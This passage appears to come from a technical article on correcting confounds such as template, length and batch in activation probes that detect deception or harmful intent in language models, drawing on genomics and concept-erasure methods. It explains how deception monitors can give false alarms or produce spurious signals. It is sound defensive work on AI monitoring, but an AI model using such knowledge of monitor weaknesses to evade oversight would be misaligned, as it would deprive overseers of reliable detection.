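In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) compared prepared answers with replies written by the probed model. The prepared answers came from DolusChat, whose honest and deceptive replies were written by humans or other companies' models. To get the probed model's own replies, the team prompted it to write an honest and a deceptive reply to each DolusChat prompt and used another language model to check them. About 90 percent of the prompts gave a usable pair.

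Probes did best when they were trained and tested on prepared answers. But when probes trained on prepared answers were tested on answers that Llama's 8-billion-parameter model wrote itself, the thresholds that caught nearly all the lies also flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Probes trained on the model's own answers raised far fewer false alarms on such answers. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the reverse mismatch, training on the model's own answers and testing on prepared ones, was almost as damaging.

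Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that prepared answers give better scores because they are shorter and follow instructions more reliably, which gives the probe a cleaner signal. A high score on prepared answers is therefore a poor guide to how well the probe will do on answers the model writes itself. The two kinds of answer also differ in length and style, so the false alarms don't show that choosing to lie produces different activations from reading a lie.

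Using the model's own answers also causes a problem, because an instruction to lie is again confounded with the label. If the builder removes the instruction before recording the activations, the model is again processing an answer that it wouldn't have given to that prompt. The builder can instead give the model the same reason to lie in every prompt, let it answer freely, and label each answer as honest or deceptive based on its content. Both kinds of answer then follow the same instructions, although the builder may need many attempts to collect enough lies.

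## Correcting activations with methods from genomics

Someone building a probe who can't collect balanced data, perhaps because the examples come from old conversation logs, can try to correct the activations instead. Biologists have many methods for correcting a table with one row per sample and one column per gene. For a probe, the rows are prompts and the columns are activation dimensions. However, biologists usually correct a finished dataset, whereas a monitor has to score each new prompt as it arrives. A correction is of little use to a monitor if it requires information that new prompts lack, such as their labels.

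### Centring and residualisation

The simplest correction is to centre each batch, which is the set of rows that share a template or source. The builder subtracts the batch's average from each of its rows and adds back the average of the whole table, so that every batch has the same average in every column. Centring assumes that a batch adds the same vector to the activations of all its prompts and that all batches contain the same mixture of labels. If one template contains most of the lies, its average includes part of the effect of lying, and centring removes that part too.

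Residualisation also works for numerical factors such as length. For each column, the builder fits the regression

h = a + cz + noise

where z is the length of the prompt, and replaces h with

h′ = h − c(z − z̄)

where z̄ is the average length. This assumes that length has a straight-line effect on each column. The builder can include several factors in the regression, as well as the label. With the label included, the regression estimates length's effect among prompts with the same label, and the builder still subtracts only the length term. This protects the label's effect, provided that both classes cover a similar range of lengths.

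For a factor with two values, residualisation without the label is the same as centring. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a post from an open-source AI research group, writes the correction as

h′ = h − (b − p)g

where b is the factor (1 or 0), p is the share of prompts with b = 1, and g is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. The post proves that regression residuals are the smallest change to the activations that leaves them linearly uncorrelated with the factor. It also warns that the correction can make the factor easier for a nonlinear classifier to recover, because the change to each activation depends on the factor's true value.

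A linear probe with weights w scores a residualised activation as

w·h′ = w·h − (w·c)(z − z̄)

Correcting for length therefore has the same effect as letting the alarm threshold vary with length. A monitor can easily do this, since it can always measure a prompt's length. Correcting for template has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each template, so the monitor has to identify which template a prompt uses.

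*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used residualisation to check a probe that predicts, from the last token of the prompt, whether Qwen3-4B will solve a programming task. On 444 tasks, the probe had an AUROC of 0.881, while prompt length alone scored 0.657. Di Cicco regressed each of the 2,560 activation dimensions on prompt length, fitting the regressions only on the training part of each of 50 random splits. Removing the variation predicted by length lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.842.

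Most of the probe's signal therefore isn't a linear effect of prompt length. But the regression doesn't remove nonlinear effects or control for task difficulty, which the model may represent in other ways. Di Cicco also stopped each answer at 1,024 tokens, so some failures may be answers that were cut off. Merzouk and colleagues found that activations at this position contain information about the length of the coming reply, and removing prompt length doesn't necessarily remove that information. The probe might partly predict long answers rather than wrong ones.

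### ComBat

Evan Johnson, Cheng Li and Ariel Rabinovic published ComBat in 2007 for gene-expression studies with small batches. It corrects a batch's spread as well as its average. For prompt i in batch b, the model for column j is

hᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼyᵢ + γ_bj + s_bj εᵢⱼ

Here β and γ are the effects of the label and the batch, as before, α is the column's overall average, and s scales the noise ε in that batch. The method has five steps:

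1. Regress each column on the label and the batch, using all the prompts. This gives pooled estimates of α and β, and of the column's noise level σ.
2. Subtract α + βy from each value and divide by σ. Call the result r.
3. For each batch and column, calculate the mean and variance of r. These are first estimates of the batch's shift and of s².
4. Move each estimate towards the typical value for that batch across all columns.
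5. Calculate the corrected value, h* = (σ/s*)(r − γ*) + α + βy, where the stars on γ and s mark the estimates from step 4.

Step 4 uses a weighted average:

γ* = (nτ²γ̂ + s²γ̄) / (nτ² + s²)

where n is the number of prompts in the batch, γ̂ is the first estimate for the column, γ̄ is the batch's average shift over all columns, and τ² is the variance of those shifts. Suppose γ̂ is 1.5, γ̄ is 0.2, τ² is 0.1 and s² is 1. With five prompts in the batch, γ* is 0.63, because ComBat gives little weight to an estimate from so few prompts. With 500 prompts it is 1.47, almost the same as the first estimate.

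Sankaran notes that ComBat was designed for batches of about 5 to 20 samples. Probe builders can usually generate hundreds of prompts per template. With batches that large, step 4 will make little difference, and ComBat is close to ordinary centring and rescaling with the label's effect protected. Step 4 also assumes that a batch's shifts in different columns are similar. That is plausible for genes measured on one chip, but less so for activations, where a few dimensions can have much larger values than the rest.

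Protecting the label causes a problem at run time, because the formula in step 5 contains y, the label the monitor is trying to predict. If the builder corrects only the averages, s* is 1 and y cancels out, leaving h* = h − σγ*, which a monitor can apply to any template in the training data.

A new template requires new estimates, which in the original method would also change the corrected training data. *Removing batch effects from purified plasma cell gene expression microarrays* (Stein, Qu and colleagues, 2015) avoids this by adjusting every batch to a fixed reference batch, specifically for use with predictive models. If a probe's training data is the reference, the probe can stay the same as new sources arrive. But the builder still needs a sample of prompts from each new source, with a share of lies or harmful requests similar to that in the training data.

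*Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tests ComBat on learned representations from BrainLM and SwiFT, two neural networks that turn a brain scan into a vector much as a language model turns text into activations. The scans came from nine groups in an attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) study. The team trained classifiers on the vectors to predict where each scan came from and whether the person had ADHD. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy before and after ComBat.

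| Vectors and classifier | Site, before | Site, after | Diagnosis, before | Diagnosis, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, linear discriminant | 94.3% | 28.5% | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| BrainLM, logistic regression | 93.9% | 27.2% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| BrainLM, nonlinear | 89.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 68.4% |
| SwiFT, linear discriminant | 89.5% | 25.4% | 71.1% | 61.0% |
| SwiFT, logistic regression | 88.6% | 31.1% | 70.2% | 60.1% |
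| SwiFT, nonlinear | 85.1% | 52.2% | 68.4% | 65.8% |

The largest site supplied 214 of the 760 people, so always guessing that site would be right 28 percent of the time. After ComBat, the linear classifiers were right about that often, but the nonlinear ones still identified the site far more often. This is expected because ComBat corrects each column separately and does not remove differences in how columns vary together.

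Both linear classifiers lost about ten points on SwiFT's vectors, so Tao and colleagues are being generous when they conclude that the diagnosis results were essentially unaffected. After the correction, both classifiers did worse than guessing "no ADHD" every time, which would have been right for 64 percent of the people. BrainLM's vectors had almost no diagnostic signal to lose. Part of SwiFT's loss may have occurred because the classifiers could no longer use the site to guess the diagnosis, since two of the sites contained no patients. However, guessing each site's more common diagnosis would be right only 67 percent of the time, so this probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

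### Harmony

ComBat applies the same shift to every prompt in a batch, but a template might affect maths questions and casual chats differently. Harmony allows for this. Ilya Korsunsky and colleagues published it in 2019 for measurements of single cells, which fall into clusters by cell type.

Harmony first reduces the table to a modest number of principal components. It then sorts the rows into overlapping clusters, with a penalty for clusters that come mostly from one batch. Within each cluster, it estimates how far each batch's average lies from the cluster's average. It then shifts each row to remove these differences, using a weighted average over the clusters the row belongs to. Harmony repeats the clustering and the shifts until the clusters stop changing.

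In probe data, the clusters might correspond to topics. Harmony assumes that the batches share clusters, which would be false if all the multiple-choice prompts were about science and all the conversational ones about cooking. Harmony uses no labels, but it requires each prompt's batch, and it usually outputs a corrected dataset rather than a formula that can be applied to new prompts.

### Factors that nobody recorded

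Sometimes the builder doesn't know which factor to correct for. For example, several people may have written the prompts without anyone recording who wrote which. Surrogate variable analysis, which Jeffrey Leek and John Storey introduced in 2007, estimates such factors from the table itself. It regresses every column on the label, looks for strong patterns across the residuals, and finds the columns that follow each pattern. From those columns it calculates a surrogate variable, with one value per prompt, that stands in for the unrecorded factor.

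The builder can then treat the surrogates like any recorded factor. *Systematic review of genome-wide gene expression studies of bipolar disorder* regressed every gene measurement on the surrogates and continued with the residuals. A dataset can have many surrogates. *Topological data analysis reveals a core gene expression backbone*, a study of flowering plants, estimated 24.

The method works best when the hidden factor has little correlation with the label. If the two are closely correlated, the regression on the label removes much of the factor from the residuals before the method searches them for patterns. In activations, the strongest remaining pattern may well be the topic or language of the prompts, which the builder may not want to remove. A surrogate variable also has values only for the prompts in the analysis, so a monitor would need a further rule to estimate its value for a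 new prompt.

Removal of unwanted variation, or RUV, uses negative controls to decide which patterns to remove. Johann Gagnon-Bartsch and Terence Speed introduced it for gene-expression data in 2012. Its model for the whole table is

Y = Xβ + Wα + ε

where Y holds the measurements, X the labels and W the unwanted factors, while β and α hold their effects on each column. The analyst chooses genes that the disease shouldn't affect, and finds the main patterns of variation among those genes alone. These patterns provide W. The analyst then regresses all the columns on X and W together and subtracts Wα. *Multiple sclerosis risk variants regulate gene expression* used 575 housekeeping genes, which maintain basic functions in every cell, as its controls.

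Activations have no obvious counterpart to a housekeeping gene. Nobody can list dimensions that lying doesn't affect, because models tend to spread each property over many dimensions. RUV can use control samples instead of control genes. *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method* describes a version that estimates unwanted factors from repeated measurements of one reference sample. Because the sample stays the same, any differences between the measurements must be unwanted. The measurements have to cover more than one batch, and *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* points out that replicates don't help if batch and biology coincide perfectly.

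Control samples may be especially useful for a monitor because its incoming prompts have no labels. Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2015), in *Correcting gene expression data*, show how to use negative controls and replicates to remove unwanted variation when the factor of interest is unobserved. They warn that careless correction can also remove that factor if it correlates with the unwanted variation.

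### Neutral text as a negative control

A negative control for a deception probe could be a set of neutral texts, such as descriptions of the weather, placed in every template the probe will be used on. These texts contain neither lies nor honest answers to a sensitive question, so any difference between their average activations in two templates comes from the templates. A simple precedent from genomics is the ratio method in the multiomics study. Researchers measure the same reference sample three times in every batch, put all the measurements on a logarithmic scale, and subtract the reference sample's average from the batch's other samples.

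Suppose a model has only two activation dimensions, and the training data are fully confounded, with every honest answer in template A and every lie in template B. The neutral texts average (1, 1) in template A and (5, 2) in template B, so changing from A to B adds (4, 1). Honest answers average (2, 3) and lies average (7, 6).

The difference-of-means direction is (7, 6) − (2, 3) = (5, 3), which combines the effects of the template and of lying. Subtracting (4, 1) from every prompt in template B moves the average lie to (3, 5), and the direction becomes (1, 2), which is the effect of lying alone. The table gives the score of a typical text in each of the four combinations, two of which are missing from the training data.

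| Text | Activation | Direction (5, 3), uncorrected | Direction (1, 2), template shift subtracted | Direction (−1, 4), uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, template A | (2, 3) | 19 | 8 | 10 |
| Lie, template A | (3, 5) | 30 | 13 | 17 |
| Honest, template B | (6, 4) | 42 | 8 | 10 |
| Lie, template B | (7, 6) | 53 | 13 | 17 |

The uncorrected probe gives an honest answer in template B a higher score than a lie in template A. Subtracting the shift fixes this, but the monitor also has to subtract it from the activations of new prompts. If the monitor applied the direction (1, 2) to raw activations, it would still score the honest answer in B at 14 and the lie in A at 13.

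The direction (−1, 4) in the last column is perpendicular to the template's shift, so changing the template can't affect the score, and a monitor can use the direction without knowing the template. But the probe ignores any part of lying's effect that is parallel to the shift. In the example, the distance between lies and honest answers falls from 2.24 along (1, 2) to 1.70 along (−1, 4).

Neutral text lets the builder separate the effect of lying from the effect of the template here, which the labelled data alone did not allow. This assumes that a template shifts the activations for neutral text and real answers by the same amount. The builder can partly check this assumption by comparing the shift across several kinds of neutral text, such as statements, questions and lists.

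The control must also lack the property the probe is meant to detect. Jayabahu's inserted answers that mention no value can't be lies, so they are a good control for a probe of false statements. But if the probe is meant to detect an intention to deceive, the instruction to lie may create that intention even before a neutral answer, and subtracting the shift would then remove the signal.

With many templates, the builder can collect the shifts in a table and find the few directions that account for most of their variation. Projecting those directions out of the activations gives a fixed transformation that may also work for a new template similar to the old ones. Sankaran describes a similar procedure in CellANOVA, a method for single-cell data that learns the directions of batch variation from control samples alone.

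Li, Kirchoff and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Molecular-Morphology Contrastive Pretraining using Deep-Learning-based Morphology Profiles*, corrected for spread instead of averages. They study how drugs change the appearance of cells, and their controls were cells treated only with DMSO, a solvent. They transformed the image vectors from each laboratory with

X̂ = X C_s^(−1/2) C_t^(1/2)

where C_s is the covariance matrix of that laboratory's control cells and C_t is that of a reference laboratory's. The formula makes the controls vary in the same way everywhere, and the team applied it to the treated cells too. Their vectors had 128 dimensions. An activation with 4,096 dimensions would need thousands of neutral texts per template, or a simplified estimate of the covariance.

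An empty template is an even simpler control. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) ran their fine-tuned models on the usual prompt without the input sentence, and subtracted the resulting activation from every token's activation. If all the prompts share one template, this subtracts the same vector from each and can't change how a linear probe ranks them. It could help when templates differ, although a model may process an empty template unusually.

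### Harmless prompts as the control

Harmless requests can serve as a control for measuring how safety training changes a model's response to harmful ones. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. Subtracting the base model's activations from the chat model's on the same requests gives a difference that includes the effect of the chat template, because researchers normally give the chat model its template and the base model plain text.

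When Nakamura gave both models the same template, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 percent of the variation in their activation differences fell by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. However, the main direction of the differences was still only weakly aligned with the refusal direction, which is the difference between the chat model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Nakamura then also subtracted the average difference between the two models on 200 harmless requests, a method called difference-in-differences. The table gives the cosine between the main direction and the refusal direction for each version.

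| Model | Usual comparison | Same template | Same template, harmless shift subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.319 | 0.337 | 0.772 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.367 | 0.388 | 0.860 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.182 | 0.179 | 0.504 |

Giving both models the same template did not remove what harmful and harmless requests had in common, and the subtraction did. But some of the agreement is built into the method. The average of the doubly subtracted differences is

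(chat, harmful − chat, harmless) − (base, harmful − base, harmless)

where each term is an average activation. The first bracket is the refusal direction itself. The high cosines therefore show that the second bracket doesn't outweigh it, but they are weaker evidence than an independent match would be.

Nakamura also removed directions from the chat models to test whether they affected refusal. Removing the top three cut Gemma's refusal rate on harmful requests from 99 percent to zero, but Llama's only from 97 to 80 percent. Removing random directions had little effect. Nakamura took the top three from the same-template comparison, before subtracting the harmless shift, so the test doesn't validate the final correction.

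### Concept erasure

Researchers who work on language models have developed their own methods for removing a factor from activations, mostly to prevent classifiers from using gender or race. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar et al., 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict the factor and removes the direction the classifier used. Other directions may still predict the factor, so the method repeats both steps on the remaining activations until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common value. The removals are combined into a single projection matrix.

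In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier could distinguish male-biased from female-biased words with 100 percent accuracy. After 35 rounds of the method, its accuracy fell to 49.3 percent. A small neural network still reached 85.0 percent, because the method removes only the information that a linear classifier can use.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training with one formula. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure. The method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions linked to the factor, and reverses the rescaling:

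r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix and P is the projection onto the directions linked to the factor after rescaling. If Σ has no inverse, a generalised inverse takes its place. For a factor with two values, P covers a single direction and the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − s(h)g, with s(h) = g·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / g·Σ⁻¹g

As before, g is the difference between the two groups' average activations. The centring formula, h − (b − p)g, uses the true value of the factor, whereas LEACE estimates it from the activation, so we don't need to know a new prompt's template. In the two-dimensional example, if the neutral texts vary equally in both dimensions apart from the template's effect, LEACE removes the part of each activation that lies along (4, 1).

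LEACE gives both groups the same average activation. Under the usual convex losses, such as logistic loss, no linear classifier can then achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations. Among all transformations Ah + c that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations. For a numerical factor such as length, LEACE removes all linear correlation between the factor and the activations.

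*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee of equal averages doesn't ensure an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose all prompts in one template score 0, while in the other, a fifth score 4 and the rest score −1. Both templates average 0, but a random prompt from the second scores higher than one from the first only 20 percent of the time, so the AUROC is 0.2.

The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole, so a linear classifier may still recover the template within the lies alone or the honest answers alone. Ravfogel and colleagues offer a variant that trains each classifier on examples from only one class of the main task, which requires that task's labels. A later method, SPLINCE, also needs these labels because it keeps LEACE's guarantee while preserving the covariance between the activations and the label.

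Neither nullspace projection nor LEACE adds computation at run time. A linear probe on the erased activations is equivalent to another linear probe on the original ones, so the builder can calculate the new weights once. When LEACE erases a two-valued factor, these weights are always perpendicular to g, like the direction (−1, 4) in the example.

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, compared the two methods on three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They erased seven properties, including sycophancy, humour and optimism, using data in which the model was instructed either to show the property or to do the opposite. They fitted each method on 120 examples, trained a new probe on another 40 and tested it on a further 40.

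| Correction | Directions removed | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.893 | 0.928 |
| LEACE | 1 | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| Random direction | 1 | 0.893 | 0.927 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 20 | 0.669 | 0.752 |
| Random directions | 20 | 0.891 | 0.927 |

LEACE removed slightly more of the signal by erasing one direction than nullspace projection did by erasing 20. Neither method reduced the new probes to chance, even though LEACE is guaranteed to do so on the data used to fit it. This is probably because 120 examples give only a rough estimate of the group averages when activations have thousands of dimensions.

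LEACE and standard nullspace projection don't require answers to be labeled as lies or truths, so a builder who wants to erase a template can use far more examples. Thousands of neutral texts, each in every template, would give a more precise estimate and keep the template unrelated to the label. The guarantee would then hold for the neutral texts, and whether it carries over to real answers depends on the same assumption as before.

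None of the four trials corrected a nuisance factor in a probe for deception, harmful intent or evaluation awareness. Di Cicco's trial comes closest because it removed the effect of length from a language-model probe, but length is one of the easier nuisance factors to measure. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether ComBat or LEACE would help correct for a persona instruction or a benchmark's format.

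### What a monitor can apply

| Method | Uses the label to fit | Needs from a new prompt | Fixed transformation for a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | No | Its batch | Yes, for known batches |
| Residualisation | Optional | The factor's value | Yes |
| ComBat, averages only | Usually | Its batch | Yes, for known batches |
| ComBat, averages and spread | Usually | Its batch, and its label if the model includes one | Only if fitted without the label |
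| Harmony | No | Its batch | Not in its usual form |
| Surrogate variable analysis | Yes | A value for each surrogate | Not without a further rule |
| RUV with control columns | Yes | A value for each unwanted factor | Not without a further rule |
| Neutral text, shift subtracted | No | Its template | Yes, for known templates |
| Neutral text, shift projected out | No | Nothing | Yes |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Only in the within-class variant | Nothing | Yes |
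| LEACE | No | Nothing | Yes |

Developers often know the template because they write the system prompt and chat format. They can measure the shift it causes in the activations and subtract it, which keeps the part of the signal that lies in the same direction. They know much less about how users will phrase their requests, so projection or LEACE is more practical for differences in style. Residualisation is enough to correct for length if the probe's score changes linearly with length, which developers can check on harmless texts.

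## How correction can erase a signal or create one

A correction that ignores the label can remove part of the difference between lies and honest answers, while one that uses the label can create a false difference. Both errors come from imbalance between batches, so they affect the datasets that most need correcting.

### Centring an unbalanced dataset

Suppose someone building a probe has 500 prompts in each of two templates. In template A, 90 percent of the prompts are deceptive, compared with 10 percent in template B. The template has no effect on the activations. Along some direction, the activations average 1 for deceptive prompts and 0 for honest ones, so the true difference is 1.

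The builder doesn't know that the template is harmless and centres each batch anyway. Subtracting the template averages, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, gives the following averages.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 0.1 (450 prompts) | −0.9 (50 prompts) | 1 |
| Template B | 0.9 (50 prompts) | −0.1 (450 prompts) | 1 |
| Both templates | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0.36 |

The difference within each template is intact, but the pooled difference has fallen to 0.36. To get the general formula, let a share p of template A's prompts be deceptive and a share 1 − p of template B's. After centring, deceptive prompts average 1 − p in A and p in B. A fraction p of all deceptive prompts are in A, so their pooled average is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p). The honest average is the negative of this, and the difference is

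4p(1 − p)

This is 1 in balanced data, 0.75 when p is 0.75, 0.04 when p is 0.99, and zero under full confounding.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, centring lowers the pooled AUROC along this direction from 0.76 to 0.60. The AUROC falls because 81 percent of the comparisons are between a deceptive prompt from template A and an honest one from template B, and centring cuts the average gap between these from 1 to 0.2. Within either template, the AUROC is still 0.76.

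Centring does less harm to the probe's direction than to its scores. It shrinks the label's effect by the same factor in every dimension, so a difference-of-means probe still points along β, though it is as noisy as one estimated from 360 balanced prompts. If the template had an effect, the centred direction would be better than the uncorrected one, which would contain 80 percent of that effect. But if a monitor centres each new source on its own average, a source where nearly every reply is a lie gets the same average score as a source with hardly any lies.

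### When label and template always coincide

Under full confounding, the activations depend only on β + γ, the sum of the label's effect and the template's. Suppose lies average 3 and honest answers average 0. The difference could come entirely from lying or entirely from the template. Both cases produce the same activations and labels, so an algorithm that receives only these must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one.

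Software may return an answer anyway. Centring assumes that β is zero, and leaving the data uncorrected assumes that γ is zero. A regression with a small penalty on its coefficients would give the label and the template about 1.5 each, which looks like an estimate, but the even split comes entirely from the penalty. Only information from outside the dataset, such as neutral texts in both templates, can separate the two effects.

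Near-complete confounding is a little better than complete confounding, because the few prompts with rare combinations of template and class make an estimate possible. If each template has 495 prompts of one class and 5 of the other, the standard error of β is 0.32 noise standard deviations. An analyst who ignored the templates would calculate a standard error of 0.06.

### Protecting the label

Including the label in the regression that estimates the template's effect avoids the shrinkage. ComBat does this when the analyst supplies the label.

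Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, showed that data corrected by such methods can make group differences look more certain than they are. The estimated batch effect contains some error, and subtracting the estimate shifts every sample in the batch by that error, leaving a new, usually smaller batch effect. If one batch holds most of the lies, the error shows up as a difference between lies and honest answers.

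To measure the problem, Nygaard and colleagues compare two sample sizes:

ν = Σ 1/(1/nᵢ₁ + 1/nᵢ₀) and ν₀ = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

Here nᵢ₁ and nᵢ₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples in batch i, and n₁ and n₀ are the totals. The true standard error of the group difference is σ/√ν, where σ is the noise level. An analysis that treats the corrected data as free of batch effects uses σ/√ν₀. With the 90 and 10 percent templates, ν is 90 and ν₀ is 250, so ν/ν₀ is 0.36, the same factor by which centring shrank the difference.

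The analyst's standard error is therefore 60 percent of the true one. A test with a nominal false positive rate of 5 percent has an actual rate of 24 percent. Across 4,096 activation dimensions with no real effect, it produces about 980 false positives instead of about 205. The relative error is larger at a stricter threshold, where a nominal rate of 0.1 percent becomes 4.8 percent.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't fix these error rates, because both standard errors shrink together. Nygaard and colleagues showed this using random numbers for 20,000 genes in 12, 120 and 1,200 samples, with a random batch effect added to a tenth of the genes. The ratio of the two groups was 1 to 5 in one batch and 5 to 1 in the other, and the problem remained at all three sample sizes.

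They also reanalysed a study that compared Copaxone, a drug for multiple sclerosis, with a generic version. Several batches contained only one of the two drugs. Correcting with ComBat while protecting the treatment gave 2,011 genes that appeared to differ. Including the batch in the statistical test instead gave 11. Some of the other 2,000 genes may really differ, since an unbalanced design has little power to detect real differences, but the data don't show that they do.

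In a second dataset, from ComBat's original paper, the counts were 1,003 and 377. The imbalance was mild (a ratio of 0.95 by the formula above), and Nygaard and colleagues found no huge difference between the two sets of p-values. The number of genes that pass a threshold can therefore exaggerate the effect of a correction.

### How the error reaches a probe

Few probe builders test single dimensions for significance, but the same error can give a probe a high score on pure noise. Suppose the activations have 4,096 independent dimensions, and neither the label nor the template affects any of them. As before, 90 percent of the prompts in one template are deceptive and 10 percent in the other. The builder fits a label-protecting correction on 800 training prompts and applies it to 200 test prompts.

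In each dimension, the estimated template effect is off by about 0.12 noise standard deviations. Over 4,096 dimensions, these errors form a vector about 7.5 standard deviations long, and the correction shifts every prompt in template A by that vector. A difference-of-means probe trained on the corrected data learns this shift and scores test prompts from A about six standard deviations above those from B. This gives an AUROC of about 0.90, compared with 0.5 without the correction.

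If the builder fits the correction on all 1,000 prompts before splitting them, the AUROC on the test prompts rises further, to about 0.998. The estimated template effect then includes averages of the test prompts grouped by label, so the corrected training data contain information about the test labels.

The size of this false signal depends on the number of dimensions relative to the number of prompts. The AUROC would be about 0.68 with 100 dimensions and about 0.82 with 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 prompts, compared with 0.5 in balanced data. Real activations have correlated dimensions, so they behave as if they had fewer than 4,096, and ComBat's averaging across columns would reduce the error further. Centring fitted on the training prompts doesn't create this false signal, because it never uses the labels.

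Other kinds of leakage don't require the label. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, removing sex, age and education from the inputs slightly improved predictions of two cognitive test scores, although removing useful information should have made them worse. The paper attributes this to the removal itself, which leaked information about these factors into the inputs, an effect described earlier in *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023). The risk is greatest when the factor correlates strongly with the target and there are many inputs, which is broadly true of most probe data.

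Nygaard and colleagues recommend balancing the design or, if that isn't possible, accounting for the batch within the analysis. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* calls the latter a one-step method. For a probe, this could mean fitting a logistic regression on both the activations and the template, so that it can account for the template while it learns the weights.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) works in the opposite direction, using a regression to predict the activations from several features at once. To test whether grammatical category matters beyond word identity, the analyst drops the category from the regression and checks whether the predictions get worse. Someone building a deception probe could do the same with the lie label and the template. Like the other methods, this needs prompts in which the label and the template don't always vary together.

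### Overcorrection in single-cell data

Single-cell genomics has the most direct evidence on how correction affects a signal. Researchers combine measurements of thousands of cells from different laboratories and try to group cells of the same type without merging different types.

*Toward informed batch correction for single-cell transcriptome integration*, a review by Li, Lücken and colleagues (2026), describes a failure in the Human Lung Cell Atlas, which combined 14 datasets. Megakaryocytes and regulatory T cells, two cell types that earlier studies had identified, became indistinguishable after correction. The review adds that what counts as a batch effect depends on the question being studied. The same is true of whether topic counts as a nuisance factor in probe data.

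Antonsson and Melsted (2025), in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, tested what correction methods do when there is no real difference between batches. They randomly labelled each cell in public datasets as batch A or batch B, applied eight common methods, and repeated this 25 times. Because the batches were assigned at random, a well-calibrated method should have changed almost nothing.

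Several methods changed the data substantially. In one set of blood cells, 179 of 2,000 genes differed between two cell types before correction, or 154 if the test also included the imaginary batch. After correction with MNN or Seurat, more than 800 differed. In cells from the small intestine, when the test included the batch, the number rose from about 200 to about 1,900 after correction with ComBat, MNN or Seurat. For three methods, a cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after correction had, on average, no overlap.

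Harmony altered the data least overall. Antonsson and Melsted attribute this partly to a feature that weakens the correction where the batches are already well mixed, and Harmony did worse when they tried to turn that feature off. ComBat also preserved the clusters of cells well, despite its problem with individual genes. On the blood cells, its clusters scored 0.93 for agreement with the original ones, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.92 for Harmony and 0.82 for Seurat.

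The test favours cautious methods, because a method that changed nothing would get a perfect result. It also favours Harmony in the gene comparison, since Harmony corrects only a compressed version of the data and leaves the gene measurements unchanged. In *scCobra allows contrastive cell embedding learning with domain adaptation*, Harmony did much worse on a dataset that included immune cells altered by an experimental treatment. Its overcorrection score was above 0.35, where 0 means minimal risk, while scVI scored 0.158 and the paper's own method, scCobra, scored 0.038. Another method, Scanorama, scored 0 but failed to bring cells of the same type together. The paper was promoting its own method, but its result is compatible with Antonsson and Melsted's, because a correction that is harmless when the batches are alike can still remove a real difference when they are not.

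Overcorrection is also hard to notice, because a plot in which the batches overlap completely looks like a success even if the correction removed the signal. *Reference-informed evaluation of batch correction for single-cell omics data with overcorrection awareness* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that no simple measure of correction quality was sensitive to overcorrection, and proposes one that relies on reference information. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* found that methods able to remove strong batch effects also tend to remove subtle biological signals, unless they have labels for the cells.

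### Planted signals in language models

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, used corrections to test whether a probe detected more than surface features of the prompt. Their probes distinguished knowledge subjects, such as anatomy, from reasoning subjects, such as formal logic, in five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. They tested each probe only on subjects excluded from its training data.

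The first correction regressed the activations on six features of the prompt, including its length and number of answer options. Before the correction, the five models had significant probes at 81, 70, 0, 92 and 88 places in the network on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. After it, no model had any. On MMLU itself, four of the five models still had significant results after the correction.

The drop to zero on MMLU-Pro exaggerates the loss of signal. With five subjects in each group, there are only 126 distinct ways to divide them, so no p-value can be below 0.008. In a model with 96 places to test, at least 16 must reach that minimum for any to be significant after adjustment for multiple tests. A modest loss of signal can therefore reduce the number of significant places from 81 to zero. The MMLU data have eight subjects in each group and 6,435 possible divisions, so the test can produce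 much smaller p-values.

A second correction removed whatever a regression could predict from the prompt's character sequences. After this correction, no model passed the study's threshold of p < 0.01 on MMLU, though four had p-values below 0.05. To test whether the corrected pipeline could detect a real signal, the researchers planted signals of known size. They divided the MMLU subjects arbitrarily, shifted one group's activations along a random direction at one place in OLMo 3 7B, and ran the corrected pipeline. They tried ten directions at each signal size.

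| Planted difference, in standard deviations | Directions detected | Average probe score (macro-F1) |
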